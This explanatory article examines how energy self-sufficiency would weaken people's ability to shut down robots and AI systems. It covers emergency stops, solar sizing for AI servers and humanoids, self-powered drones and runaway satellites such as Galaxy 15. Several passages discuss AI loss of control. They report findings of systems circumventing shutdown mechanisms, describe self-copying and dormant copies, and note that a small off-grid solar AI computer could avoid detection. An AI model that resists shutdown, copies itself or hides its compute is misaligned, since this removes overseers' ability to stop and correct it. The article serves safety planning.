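# Energy self-sufficiency and the ability to shut down autonomous systems

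## What does it mean to control a machine through its power supply?

Nearly every machine in use today runs on human-supplied power, meaning energy that reaches it only because people generate, deliver or pay for it. When they stop, the machine stops too, either at once or when its battery or tank is empty. This gives people a form of control that they rarely have to think about.

Energy self-sufficiency would weaken people's ability to control a machine through its power supply. A machine is self-sufficient in energy when it can gather at least as much energy as it uses, even over its worst season, without help from people. Many satellites already do this with solar panels. This matters more as robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems work with less supervision, because cutting off power is one of the few controls that work even when a machine's software does not behave as intended.

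### The emergency stop

The familiar example is the red emergency stop button on a factory machine. *Safety of machinery* (2015), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as ISO 13850, requires that a person be able to trigger the stop with a single action. The stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, except other protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. It must stay in effect until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself start the machine.

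Engineers sort stops into categories defined in IEC 60204-1, a companion standard on electrical equipment. *Standards and options for e-stops*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design, explains that a category 0 stop immediately removes power from the machine's actuators, the parts that produce motion, such as motors, solenoids and hydraulic cylinders. A category 1 stop lets the machine brake under power and cuts power to the actuators once it is at rest, which suits machines such as a heavy drum that would otherwise keep spinning.

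Cutting the power is the last resort because it doesn't depend on the software that runs the machine. A stop command works only if the control program receives it, interprets it correctly and carries it out, which a crashed or faulty program may not do. A motor stops driving the machine when it loses current, whatever the program computes.

Emergency stops can involve software. In 2002 the US standard for industrial machinery, NFPA 79, began to allow programmable safety controllers in the emergency-stop circuit, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*. But these are separate controllers designed for safety functions, so the software that might be misbehaving still has no part in the decision to stop.

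Cutting the power can also be dangerous. A magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece with an electromagnet, can let go when the current fails, so ISO notes in its standard that such equipment may have to stay on. ISO also treats the emergency stop only as a supplement to guards and other safeguards.

The designer must also make it possible for a person to decide to press the button without first considering the consequences. This is achievable for a lathe but much harder for a large computing site whose customers include hospitals and banks, where people who have to work out what else will shut down may have good reason to hesitate.

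"Removing power" can also mean two things. An emergency stop breaks the connection between the energy source and the motor, inside the machine or close to it. It works just as well on a robot with its own solar panel, provided somebody can reach the button. Withholding power means no longer delivering energy from outside, and it works at a distance, even on machines that nobody can reach or find. Energy self-sufficiency makes only withholding ineffective, so it matters most for machines that are remote, numerous, hidden or dangerous to approach.

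### Butler and Turing

The idea that machines depend on people for fuel is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country that destroyed its advanced machines centuries earlier, after a civil war that is said to have halved its population. He translates the treatise that started the revolt, which argues that machines might develop much as animals have, only faster. The treatise describes a stoker as a kind of cook for the engine, and says that miners, coal merchants and the crews of coal trains all work to feed it.

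Butler's author sees servitude in machines' dependence on people for power, where a safety engineer would see an off switch. He points out that people also depend on machines, and would die out within weeks if they lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make more. That dependence is still the main difficulty with cutting the power to anything important.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined machines that think more intelligently than people do. He allowed that people might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (Turing, 1951), but mentioned this only in passing, to argue that even then people would feel humbled as a species. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines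 to take control eventually, and cited *Erewhon*.

Turing did not ask whether the power switch would keep working, and he had little reason to, because the computer at Manchester filled a room and ran on mains electricity.

### One robot, many robots, and software

What counts as shutting something down depends on what the thing is.

A single robot is shut down when its actuators have no power and will not get any unless a person decides to restore it. If the robot runs on a battery, people can turn it off at its switch or stop it from recharging and wait for the battery to run out. The length of that wait is the robot's storage time, which is how long a system keeps running on batteries, fuel or other stocks after its supply ends.

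A fleet of robots is shut down when every unit has stopped, or at least when the units still running cannot restore the others. People can deny the whole fleet its charging stations without finding each robot, but the last one stops only when the longest-lasting energy store is empty. ISO's emergency-stop rules allow one button to cover a group of machines, but they define its reach by what a person nearby can see and recognise as a hazard. They therefore offer limited help with a fleet spread over a region, which nobody can see from one place. If the fleet could also make and install new units or parts as fast as old ones fail, with no human labour, people would have to stop that production too. A fleet could have this ability without being self-sufficient in energy, and vice versa.

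Unlike a robot, software has no body to switch off. Cutting power to the computers running an AI model stops it there, but copies in other buildings can keep running. A copy saved on a disk needs no power, and a person or another program can run it later. Shutting down software therefore means that no computer is running it and that nothing outside human control can start it again. Cutting power can meet the first condition, but the second depends mostly on who holds the copies and who has access to suitable computers.

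### Where the threshold lies

The threshold that matters for this form of control is the point at which withdrawing human-supplied power no longer stops the system.

A little arithmetic makes this precise. Suppose a machine holds a stock of energy E, uses power at an average rate U, and gathers power for itself at an average rate S. Once people withdraw their supply, the machine lives on its stock and on whatever it gathers. If S is smaller than U, it runs for a time

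t = E / (U − S)

and then stops. If S is at least as large as U, even in the worst season, and the stock is big enough to cover nights and bad weather, then it does not stop for lack of energy at all.

A robot that uses 100 watts and has a one-kilowatt-hour battery lasts 10 hours with no energy source of its own. A solar panel that averages 60 watts extends that to 25 hours, and one that averages 90 watts extends it to 100 hours. At an average of 100 watts, the robot can run indefinitely. Running time increases fastest as the panel's output approaches the robot's consumption, so a machine that looks safely dependent on outside power may need only a modest improvement in its panel or reduction in its consumption to become self-sufficient.

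A solar-powered robot that shuts down every night and restarts at sunrise has not stopped in the relevant sense, because it resumes without anybody's help. A machine that survives a power cut by entering a low-power sleep has stopped only if it cannot gather enough energy to resume the activity people wanted to end. A data centre with its own gas turbines may be independent of the public grid, but it has not passed the threshold, because people still produce and deliver the gas. An AI system that bought electricity with money it had earned would still be using human-supplied power, because people would be generating and delivering it. Those people might not know whom they were supplying, but that is a different problem.

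People can still stop a machine that has crossed the threshold of energy self-sufficiency by seizing it, breaking it, covering its solar panels or waiting for its parts to wear out. A resource dependence is a system's need for something it cannot provide for itself. Energy is one of several, and chips, spare parts, network access and labour may be harder to do without.

Arguments about "pulling the plug" often run together three questions:

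- Can people cut the supply?
- Does the system stop when they do?
- Does it stay stopped?

On a factory machine, the emergency-stop rules cover more or less all of these. The button must be available at all times, pressing it removes power from the actuators, and nothing restarts until a person resets it. Preventing a restart still requires extra precautions. ISO says that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start-up, and maintenance workers commonly padlock the main switch in the off position before they reach into a machine.

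Outside a factory, the answers can differ. People may have a working switch but no authority to use it, or may be unable to accept the consequences of using it. They may cut the supply and find that batteries, generators or sunlight keep the system running. Or the system may stop, but a stored copy may start up elsewhere a week later. The threshold concerns only whether the system stops. The claim that people can always pull the plug is usually about whether they can cut the supply, and the reply that an AI system could copy itself is about whether it would stay stopped, so both may be right.

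### Loss of control

The ability to cut off a system's power would matter most during a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some considering it implausible and others thinking it likely enough, given the stakes, to deserve serious preparation.

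*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for a system that departs so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. If a company cannot stop its own model but the electricity utility easily can, this definition counts that as a loss of control, but the stricter one does not. The stricter definition is more useful here because it includes the people who control the power supply.

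A system that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, including a harmless one. A system that can infer that being off would leave its task unfinished therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

There is already some evidence of AI systems acting to avoid shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list such actions among their warning signs, and the findings they collect include systems that circumvented a shutdown mechanism to continue a task. A mechanism that such software can reach is a poor last resort for stopping it. This is the old argument for the category 0 stop, now applied to AI systems.

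Gruetzemacher bases a response plan on what AI systems need to keep operating, and names five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. On this account, a system needs all five to function at global scale but may survive locally with only some of them. Power may therefore not be the only dependency worth guarding, and a power cut that ends a worldwide operation might leave parts of the system running locally. How emergency plans would use such cuts, and what losses the cuts would cause, depends on how data centres get their electricity.

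Most of the terms used here for dealing with the remnants are borrowed from pest control. Containment means stopping a population or system from spreading or acting freely, without necessarily removing it. Eradication means permanently removing an entire population from a defined area, through a campaign with an end date. Suppression, which pest managers also call continuing control, means keeping numbers low through removal that never ends.

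Gruetzemacher makes much the same distinction for AI. Containment denies the system its infrastructure, but the system may survive, so people have to eliminate the threat before they relax the measures, or it will return. The obvious worry is dormant copies on scattered devices. A power cut that nobody can ever safely reverse would amount to suppression, and it would continue to harm society.

### Why invasive species are a useful comparison

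Nobody has yet had to remove a self-sustaining population of machines. The closest evidence may come from invasive species, which are plants and animals that people carried to a new place, deliberately or by accident, and that then spread and did harm there. No one directs these populations, and once established they need no one's permission or help to continue.

People have tried hundreds of times to get rid of invasive species, often on islands, and have recorded the failures as well as the successes. Researchers can use those records to study what the successful campaigns had in common, such as whether the hunters could reach every animal, instead of reasoning only from imagined cases. The records also cover species that live largely on food and shelter that people provide unintentionally, such as the house mouse, so invaders that depend on people can be compared with invaders that do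 not. This comparison is close to the question about machines that depend on people for power.

Turing chose the pig and the rat as examples of rivals that people no longer worry about. Both are among the animals that conservationists have worked hardest to remove from islands, and neither has a power supply that anyone can cut. The comparison with machines has limits. Rats have to breed to multiply, while a program can send a copy of itself over a network or leave one on a disk for later, but machines do not yet build their own physical replacements.

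## When can a machine supply its own energy?

A machine that gathers its own energy can keep running all year only if it has enough for the periods when energy is scarcest. A solar-powered buoy may have electricity to spare in July and run out of power in December, and a robot with a good solar panel may run out after three days of cloud. Whether a machine is self-sufficient therefore depends on where it is and what it is doing, as well as on its design.

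### The energy balance

The threshold of self-sufficiency comes down to two conditions. In the worst season, the power gathered, S, must on average match the power used, U, and the store of energy, E, must last through the longest gap, G, in which the machine gathers nothing:

S ≥ U and E ≥ U × G

S counts energy after conversion, so for a solar panel it is the electricity produced, not the sunlight received. U includes everything that draws on the supply, such as computing, radio, heating and the current a standing robot's motors need to keep it upright. The worst season is when supply is lowest relative to use, which is usually midwinter for a solar machine far from the equator. G is at least one night and often several overcast days. If the panel still produces a little under cloud, the store only has to cover the shortfall.

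Engineers who design wireless sensors call this energy-neutral operation, but they average energy use and harvest over different periods. In *ECO* (2021), which describes how to ration energy in small connected devices, the battery has to return to its starting level by the end of each day. *Energy-Neutral Coverage Optimization by Joint Deployment and Scheduling in Ambient IoT Devices* (2026) uses a looser rule that long-term average use cannot exceed the long-term average harvest. The daily rule works with a small battery but makes the device do less on a dull day. The looser rule lets a device run its battery down for weeks if the battery is big enough.

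An assessment of whether people can stop a machine by withholding power should use the machine's energy balance in its worst season. A machine that generates as much energy as it uses over a full year may still empty its battery in December. It then needs outside power to keep running, or it sits idle until spring.

Real batteries also return less energy than they take in, and they lose some charge while they sit. *Towards Large-Scale Autonomous Wireless Sensor Networks* (2019) includes both losses in the energy balance and reports that a nickel-metal hydride battery keeps only 80% of its capacity after 500 deep cycles. At one deep cycle a night, it reaches that point in about 16 months. A battery that can barely power the machine through the longest night when new will soon be too small.

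### How much panel a machine needs

Solar engineers measure sunlight in peak sun-hours. One peak sun-hour is the energy from an hour of full sun, at 1,000 watts per square metre. A site with five peak sun-hours a day receives 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) on each square metre, however long the day lasts. A one-square-metre panel that converts 20% of this yields 1 kWh a day, an average of 42 watts over 24 hours.

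The panel area A that a machine needs, in square metres, is then

A = 24 × U / (1,000 × e × h)

where U is in watts, e is the panel's efficiency and h is the number of peak sun-hours a day. At 20% efficiency and five sun-hours, a 50-watt device needs about 1.2 square metres, the size of a small table. An AI server that draws 10 kilowatts (kW) needs about 240 square metres, slightly less than a tennis court. It also needs about 140 kWh of storage to get through a 14-hour night, roughly what two electric cars carry. A 100-megawatt data centre needs about 2.4 square kilometres of panel, a square about 1.5 kilometres on each side, and 1,400 megawatt-hours of storage.

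These figures leave out losses. If a battery returns 90% of the energy put into it, and a machine draws on it for 14 hours out of 24, the panel has to be about 6% larger. Dust, heat and wiring cause further losses. Rows of panels also need space between them, so the site is larger than the panels.

Winter reduces output much more than any of these losses. Suppose a cloudy winter at high latitude brings only one peak sun-hour a day. Each square metre then yields 0.2 kWh a day, an average of about 8 watts, so each system needs five times the panel area. The 50-watt device needs 6 square metres, the server 1,200 and the data centre 12 square kilometres. They also need more storage. Three days without useful sun would take 720 kWh from the server's batteries, five times what it needs for one night.

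Storing summer sunlight for the winter is hardly practical. With its original 240-square-metre array, the server would collect 48 kWh on a winter day but need 240 kWh. Covering that shortfall for 60 days would take about 11,500 kWh of storage, more than 80 times what it needs to run overnight. Building a larger array, moving the machine to a sunnier place or reducing its workload would be easier.

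The server would need much less energy if it ran for only part of the day. On 48 kWh a day, it could run at full power for almost five hours each day. That would be useless to a paying customer, but anyone trying to shut the server down would still have a working machine to deal with.

### What AI computers and robots really use

The 10-kilowatt server is realistic for expensive hardware under heavy load. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) studied servers with eight Nvidia B200 or B300 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computation. They measured one GPU in each server and assumed that the other seven drew about the same power. On the heaviest image-recognition task, the GPUs drew 95–97% of their limits, which are 1,000 watts for the B200 and 1,100 watts for the B300. Eight of them would therefore use about 8 kW before counting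 the ordinary processors, fans and power supplies. On a task that kept the GPUs waiting between small operations, the B300 drew only 36% of its limit.

Language models often need less power. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested models whose trained parameters anyone can download. When a server with eight older H100 chips handled one request at a time, the chips drew 1.7–1.9 kW running models that use only part of their network for each word, and 3.2 kW running a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all of its network. Serving many requests at once raised power by about half and output elevenfold.

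Those figures cover only the GPUs. Yang and Armour cite production measurements from Google in which total energy, including idle capacity, host computers and building overheads, was about 1.7 times what the active chips used. If the same ratio holds, a busy eight-chip server would need between 4 and 8 kW, depending on the model.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the power use of a whole server rather than estimating it. The server had two GPUs and ran Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, as an agent that fixes software. It drew 1,406 watts on average, of which the GPUs used only 785. Each task took about 0.83 kWh, so one square metre of solar panel in a sunny place would gather enough energy for roughly one task a day.

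Much smaller machines can run the same model. Yang and Armour also ran it on Nvidia's GB10, a desktop AI computer. Across their tests, the non-GPU parts of its chip package drew a steady 34 watts and accounted for 41% of the package's energy, which implies a total of roughly 80 watts. The package used about the same energy per unit of work as a workstation card with a 600-watt limit, but took much longer. Power supply losses, fans and storage would add to the 80 watts, but about two square metres of solar panel could still keep a capable model running slowly in a sunny place, and about ten could do so in the dull winter.

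Humanoid robots use power even when they stand still. Their motors have to keep producing torque to hold the body up, which takes current and generates heat, as Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii explain in *Stay Seated* (2026). They trained a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, to push itself around on an office chair that bears part of its weight. Movement adds further losses. When Deniz, Vega and Parsons measured the power use of a G1's left arm in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model* (2026), friction was the largest loss in five of its seven joints.

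The best available estimate of a working humanoid's power draw comes from a manufacturer. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* reports that the Figure 03 robot has a 2.3 kWh battery and runs for five hours "at peak performance", which implies an average power draw of 460 watts. If the claimed running time is optimistic, the true draw is higher.

| Machine | Average power | Panel at 5 sun-hours | Panel at 1 sun-hour | Storage for a 14-hour night | Basis |
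|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB10 desktop AI computer, chip package only | 80 W | 2 m² | 10 m² | 1.1 kWh | Derived from Yang and Armour |
| Figure 03, working | 460 W | 11 m² | 55 m² | 6.4 kWh | Specification from Figure |
| Two-GPU server, coding agent | 1.4 kW | 34 m² | 170 m² | 20 kWh | Luo and colleagues |
| Eight B200 or B300 chips at full load, chips only | 8 kW | 190 m² | 960 m² | 110 kWh | Derived from Zand and colleagues |

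A humanoid robot cannot carry 11 square metres of solar panels. Half a square metre on its back would collect about 0.5 kWh on a good day, enough for an hour's work. The robot would have to sit or lie down with its motors off for most of the remaining time, because standing still also takes power.

### Machines that live on sun, wind and waves

Small sailing drones have the best record on Earth of supplying their own energy. According to pv magazine's *Ocean-going saildrones tap solar, wind for long-duration monitoring* (2025), all uncrewed vessels made by the US company Saildrone use wind for propulsion and solar panels as their main source of electricity. The smallest, the Explorer, moves by wind alone. Saildrone lists it as 7 metres long, with an average speed of 1–3 knots and an endurance of more than 12 months.

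The vessel SD 1079 spent 370 days at sea in the tropical Atlantic and sailed 11,910 nautical miles, Sail-World Cruising reported. Its average speed was 1.3 knots, about half walking pace. Because the voyage lasted more than a year, it included the worst season on the route. That makes it stronger evidence of self-sufficiency than a long summer mission, although tropical winters are mild.

Much of this success comes from using wind for propulsion and sunlight for electricity. Moving a boat takes far more energy than running its instruments, and a sail provides that energy directly, without panels, batteries or motors. The electrical supply can still run short. NASA describes a mission to record bats off San Francisco in which fog reduced an Explorer's solar generation, and its operators used solar data to plan its energy use.

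Wave-powered craft similarly use one energy source for propulsion and another for electronics. The Wave Glider, made by Liquid Robotics, has a float on the surface and a set of wings several metres below it. The wings turn the up-and-down motion of the waves into forward thrust, while solar panels on the float power the electronics. In 2012 one Wave Glider reached Australia about a year after leaving San Francisco.

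Flying on sunlight is harder, because an aircraft must use energy all night to stay up. Zephyr, an uncrewed solar aircraft made by the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, holds the record for continuous flight. It has a 25-metre wingspan but weighs only 70 kilograms. AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* gives the duration as 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, ending on 28 April 2025.

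By a rough calculation, such an aircraft needs little power to stay in the air. Level flight takes power equal to the aircraft's weight times its speed, divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. Assuming a speed of 20 metres a second and a ratio of 25, Zephyr would need about 550 watts, plus losses in its motors and propellers. A working humanoid robot uses about as much, but Zephyr has a very long wing for its solar cells and flies above the clouds.

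The flight ended when the aircraft had to ditch in the Indian Ocean. AALTO was still investigating why when Aerospace America interviewed its executives. The previous prototype flew for 64 days in 2022 and crashed in severe turbulence as it came down. AALTO wants flights of 200 days, which it has not achieved. Zephyr has replaced the energy it used each night on the following day more than 60 times in a row, but it has not yet flown through a full year.

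Solar airships are at an earlier stage. Sceye says that its SE2 airship, launched from New Mexico in March 2026, flew for more than 12 days and maintained its power, position and altitude through each day and night. A flight of that length can show that an airship collects enough energy by day to last the night, but not that it can do so in every season.

Efforts to gather energy under water have produced fewer results. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA tests undersea Manta Ray drone prototype*, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began its Manta Ray programme in 2020. The programme's aims included harvesting energy under the sea for long missions.

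Northrop Grumman tested its full-size Manta Ray prototype at sea off California in February and March 2024. The tests demonstrated how the vehicle moves and steers using changes in buoyancy, propellers and control surfaces, according to DARPA's *Manta Ray UUV Prototype Completes In-Water Testing* (2024). A second contractor, PacMar Technologies, was still testing a separate energy-harvesting system that year, according to I-Connect007's *Manta Ray UUV Prototype Completes In-Water Testing*. By 2025 the vehicle was on its way to the US Navy, as The Robot Report noted. Manta Ray counts as an efficient vehicle because gliding on changes in buoyancy uses little energy, but the 2024 sea trial does not show that it can replace the energy it uses.

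A few engineers have tried to build robots that run on organic matter. From the early 2000s, researchers in Bristol built a series of small robots called EcoBot, powered by microbial fuel cells in which bacteria break down food such as dead flies and release electrons. The cells produced so little power that the robots had to store charge between short movements and could not do useful work. DARPA funded the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), a project to build a vehicle that would collect wood and other plant matter and burn it in a steam engine. The project remained mostly a plan and did not lead to a robot that could find its own fuel in the field.

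### Machines that recharge themselves but still depend on people

Other machines can recharge without anyone plugging them in, but they still use power that people supply. *Autonomous Overhead Powerline Recharging for Uninterrupted Drone Operations* (Hoang, Nyboe and colleagues, 2024) describes a 4.3-kilogram drone that finds a live power line, grips the cable with a magnetic core and charges from the cable's current. In a test in Denmark, it completed five cycles of flying and charging in just over two hours. A person at a laptop chose when each charge began and ended, but the drone did everything else itself.

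Hoang and colleagues describe the drone's endurance as "essentially unlimited", though it would spend most of that time charging. It can fly for 7.5 minutes on the usable 55% of its battery, or about 85 watt-hours, so it uses roughly 680 watts in the air. The test line carried about 300 amperes and supplied 50 watts. At that rate, recharging would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes, and the drone would spend about 7% of its time in the air. The researchers calculate that a line carrying 1,000 amperes would recharge it in 28 minutes, which would raise its time in the air to about 21%.

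The drone can gather energy only while a current flows, so a grid operator could ground it by switching off the line, but everyone else who relied on that line would lose power too. The drone depends on people, but they may have no convenient way to cut off power to the drone alone.

Factory robots that change their own batteries are easier to cut off from power. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) says that the humanoid runs for four hours on a battery, or two with heavy lifting, then walks to a station and swaps the battery in three minutes. The batteries recharge from an ordinary 110-volt supply in an hour and a half. If the building lost power, an Atlas with one charged spare would do about eight hours of light work and then stop.

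Several robots can replace or recharge their own batteries. UBTech's Walker S2 swaps its battery automatically, which lets it operate almost continuously, according to MERICS, a research institute that studies China. UBTech claims that its successor, the Walker S3, runs for up to eight hours on a charge, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). Galbot advertises round-the-clock operation for its S1, which also changes its own battery, but TechRepublic's *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* notes that this is a manufacturer's claim. According to Figure, its Figure 03 recharges by stepping onto a wireless stand and drawing 2 kW through coils in its feet.

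All of this removes the need for a worker to change the battery or plug in the cable. The people who run the power station and the grid can still cut the supply, and a larger battery only delays the robot's shutdown. A charging station with its own solar panels would be different. People would have to build the panels, but once they were in place, nobody would have to generate, deliver or pay for the energy.

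### What self-sufficiency costs

Low-power sensors, small sailing and wave-powered craft, and satellites, many of which get sunlight with few interruptions, already supply their own energy. Solar aircraft can do so for a couple of months. Humanoids, multi-rotor drones and large AI servers cannot carry a solar panel large enough to power them. The energy a machine can gather depends mostly on its surface area, while the energy needed to lift or move it rises with its weight. Doubling a robot's length, width and height gives it four times the surface but eight times the weight, so making it bigger does not help.

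Self-sufficient vehicles are mostly slow. The power a motor-driven boat needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going twice as fast takes about eight times the solar panel area. A sail can propel a boat without that power, but the boat then depends on the wind.

Machines that run on sun and wind also carry little. Zephyr gains its endurance by being so light that ordinary weather can destroy it. Saildrone's larger vessels, which do jobs such as ocean mapping and maritime security, still move by wind but have diesel generators to help charge their batteries, so they depend partly on people for fuel. Saildrone has long experience of running boats on sun and wind, so its choice to use fuel in its larger craft suggests that the limit on payload is real.

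The energy needed for computing has fallen more than a machine's other energy needs. The 50-watt device with 1.2 square metres of panel gathers 1.2 kWh on a sunny day. That would be enough for about 51 minutes on the two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues measured, or about 15 hours on the GB10's chip package. With that much energy, a machine cannot serve thousands of users or train a large model, but it could run a capable model for part of every day.

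A fixed solar array can be larger than one a machine could carry. Eleven square metres of panels, with enough batteries, would power one working humanoid robot in a sunny climate. But the robot would have to keep returning to the array, and people could find it and disconnect the panels. They could do the same to a solar data centre, whose panels would cover several square kilometres and be impossible to hide.

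A small AI computer could run on two to ten square metres of solar panel and a modest battery, which would fit on a shed roof and look like any other household solar installation. The computer would work slowly and would need a network connection to affect anything far away. But cutting off grid power would not stop it, and it would create no unusual demand on the grid that might lead anyone to look for it.

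## What has happened when self-powered machines could not be switched off?

Satellites have run on their own energy for longer than any other machines, and they are hard to reach and switch off by hand. Several kept transmitting after people wanted them to stop, because their solar panels still worked but they could no longer receive commands, or never could. Land mines pose a similar problem for armies because they are dangerous to approach, and some now stop working when a battery runs out.

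### Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15 is a television satellite that Intelsat kept at a fixed point above the equator to serve broadcasters in North America. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to commands. Intelsat officials told SpaceNews that a discharge of static electricity had upset the software in its command equipment. Almost everything else still worked. The satellite kept its antennas pointed at Earth and its solar panels pointed at the sun, so it had all the power it needed. Weeden (2011), in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, compared it to an open microphone because it would rebroadcast any signal that reached it in its frequency band.

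Galaxy 15 also began to drift. The Earth's gravity is slightly uneven, so a satellite in this orbit has to fire its thrusters occasionally to hold its position, and Galaxy 15 did so only on command from the ground. It moved slowly east towards other satellites that used the same frequencies. When a broadcaster sent a programme up to one of them, Galaxy 15 could pick up the signal and send down a second copy that interfered with the first.

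Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to the Galaxy 15 satellite without success, according to Space.com's *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails* (2010). On 3 May it transmitted stronger signals for about 30 minutes, hoping to make the satellite's power system malfunction and shut down the payload, the equipment that relays broadcasts. It kept the attempt short because the signals could endanger other spacecraft nearby. The attempt failed, and Intelsat had no other specific method to try.

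Operators of nearby satellites had to work around Galaxy 15. The first satellite in its path was AMC-11, operated by SES. As Galaxy 15 approached from the west, SES moved AMC-11 to the far end of its orbital slot, then quickly moved it back past Galaxy 15, according to SpaceNews. Meanwhile, AMC-11's customers sent their signals through a 19-metre antenna in Maryland (Via Satellite, 2010). A large antenna produces a narrow beam, so very little of the signal meant for AMC-11 reached Galaxy 15 to be rebroadcast.

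Operators managed 15 of these fly-bys. In two of them, Galaxy 15 came within 0.4 degrees of another satellite, about 300 kilometres at that altitude. The harm was small. Weeden lists a brief interruption on 6 December to a feed of US weather data, and the satellite also drifted too far out of position to provide a navigation service for aircraft over Alaska. Intelsat's staff spent thousands of hours on the problem, but the operating cost was less than $1 million, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* (2011).

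This containment was easy for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The satellite drifted slowly along a predictable path, Intelsat had a spare in orbit for its customers, and rival companies cooperated.

### How a power failure ended it

Intelsat expected the satellite to lose power eventually. The satellite turns itself by speeding up or slowing down heavy wheels inside its body. Small, steady forces such as the pressure of sunlight would gradually turn it if the wheels didn't spin faster and faster to compensate. Controllers normally send a command that lets the wheels slow down again. Without that command, the wheels reach their top speed and can no longer hold the satellite steady. Its panels then turn away from the sun, and it runs on its battery. Engineers thought a nearly empty battery would make the command unit restart.

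The wait was much longer than they first expected. In May 2010 the estimate was late July or early August. The satellite was still running in October, and Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010) put this down to time spent in the Earth's shadow, which had slowed the build-up in the wheels. Hall (2011), in *AMOS Galaxy 15 Satellite Observations and Analysis*, gives the sequence that followed:

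1. On 17 December, 256 days after the fault, the wheels saturated. The satellite lost its lock on Earth and soon had too little power to run its transmitters.
2. The battery drained over the next six days. It probably took that long because the wheels were saturated for only about half of each day, which let the satellite steady itself and partly recharge in the other half.
3. On 23 December the battery was low enough for the command unit to reset. The satellite began to accept commands again, and controllers put it in a safe mode.

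Galaxy 15 met the energy-balance condition for as long as it could face the sun. It stopped because it still depended on people for the routine task of slowing its wheels, and nobody could do it. A satellite able to slow its own wheels might have kept transmitting for years. Despite Galaxy 15's dependence on people, Intelsat could not choose when it would stop, and the company's later predictions were accurate only to within about a month.

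### A timer succeeds where commands fail

Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, then wrote new software for the satellite. It was designed to keep the satellite responsive to commands after another static discharge, and to shut down the payload if 21 days passed without specific commands from the ground. Clark (2011) reported in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* that Intelsat had already sent the software to its other satellites of the same design.

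Had Galaxy 15 carried this timer in April 2010, it would have fallen silent around 26 April, about four weeks before it reached AMC-11.

Intelsat needed the timer in August 2022, when it lost command of Galaxy 15 again, probably because of space weather. The company lost contact on 10 August, regained it on 14 August and lost it again the next day. It told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that the payload would switch itself off if no command arrived by 31 August, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022). The payload stopped transmitting on 31 August.

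Via Satellite (2022) reported that Intelsat's engineers had shut down Galaxy 15's payload, but Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) attributes the shutdown to the automatic timer. The timer is the more plausible cause, because the payload shut down on the date Intelsat had given in advance, while the satellite was not accepting commands.

The software meant to keep the satellite responsive did not prevent the second loss of control, although a different fault may have caused it. The timer limited the uncontrolled broadcasting to three weeks, compared with more than eight months in 2010. It did not stop the satellite from drifting, so Intelsat still had to coordinate with the operators of satellites in its path.

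### Satellites that never had an off switch, or outlived it

The problem is almost as old as spaceflight. The US Naval Research Laboratory launched Vanguard 1, the first satellite with solar panels, in March 1958. Its chemical batteries ran out after 19 days, but its solar-powered transmitter worked until 1964, according to Physics Today's *Launch of Vanguard 1* (2016).

By the satellite's fifth year, Time magazine was calling it a nuisance. Its signal carried no useful information but occupied a scarce radio channel, and the magazine thought the broadcasts might well continue for 1,000 years. People had no way to turn the transmitter off, but its hardware failed within about two years, while there was still sunlight to power it.

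Engineers tried timers early on. Ferrell (1961) reported in *Space Electronics* that a timer in the satellite Explorer VII failed to shut off a transmitter in October 1960, though a similar timer in Explorer XI worked the following year. A timer doesn't need a radio link, but it can still fail to act at the set time.

Some satellites have also gone silent and later started transmitting again. Radio amateurs used AMSAT-OSCAR 7, a small communications satellite launched in November 1974, for six and a half years until its battery failed in 1981. According to AMSAT (2024), the amateur satellite organisation behind it, the battery cells short-circuited. This gave current from the solar panels an easy path that bypassed the radio, leaving it without power. The owners assumed that the satellite was dead.

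In June 2002, 21 years later, a former user heard the satellite again. One of the shorted battery cells had failed again, this time breaking the circuit, so power from the solar panels no longer short-circuited through the battery and could reach the radio. The satellite almost certainly runs on its panels alone, according to ARRL's *Happy Birthday to AO-7!* (2013), so it works only in sunlight.

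LES-1, an experimental US military communications satellite from 1965, also began transmitting again after decades of silence. The cause is unknown, but MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which built the satellite, suggests that ageing batteries or circuits may have caused a short that connected the solar cells directly to the transmitter, according to IFLScience's *Nearly half a century after being lost*. If so, LES-1 restarted because of a short circuit, the same kind of fault that had silenced OSCAR 7.

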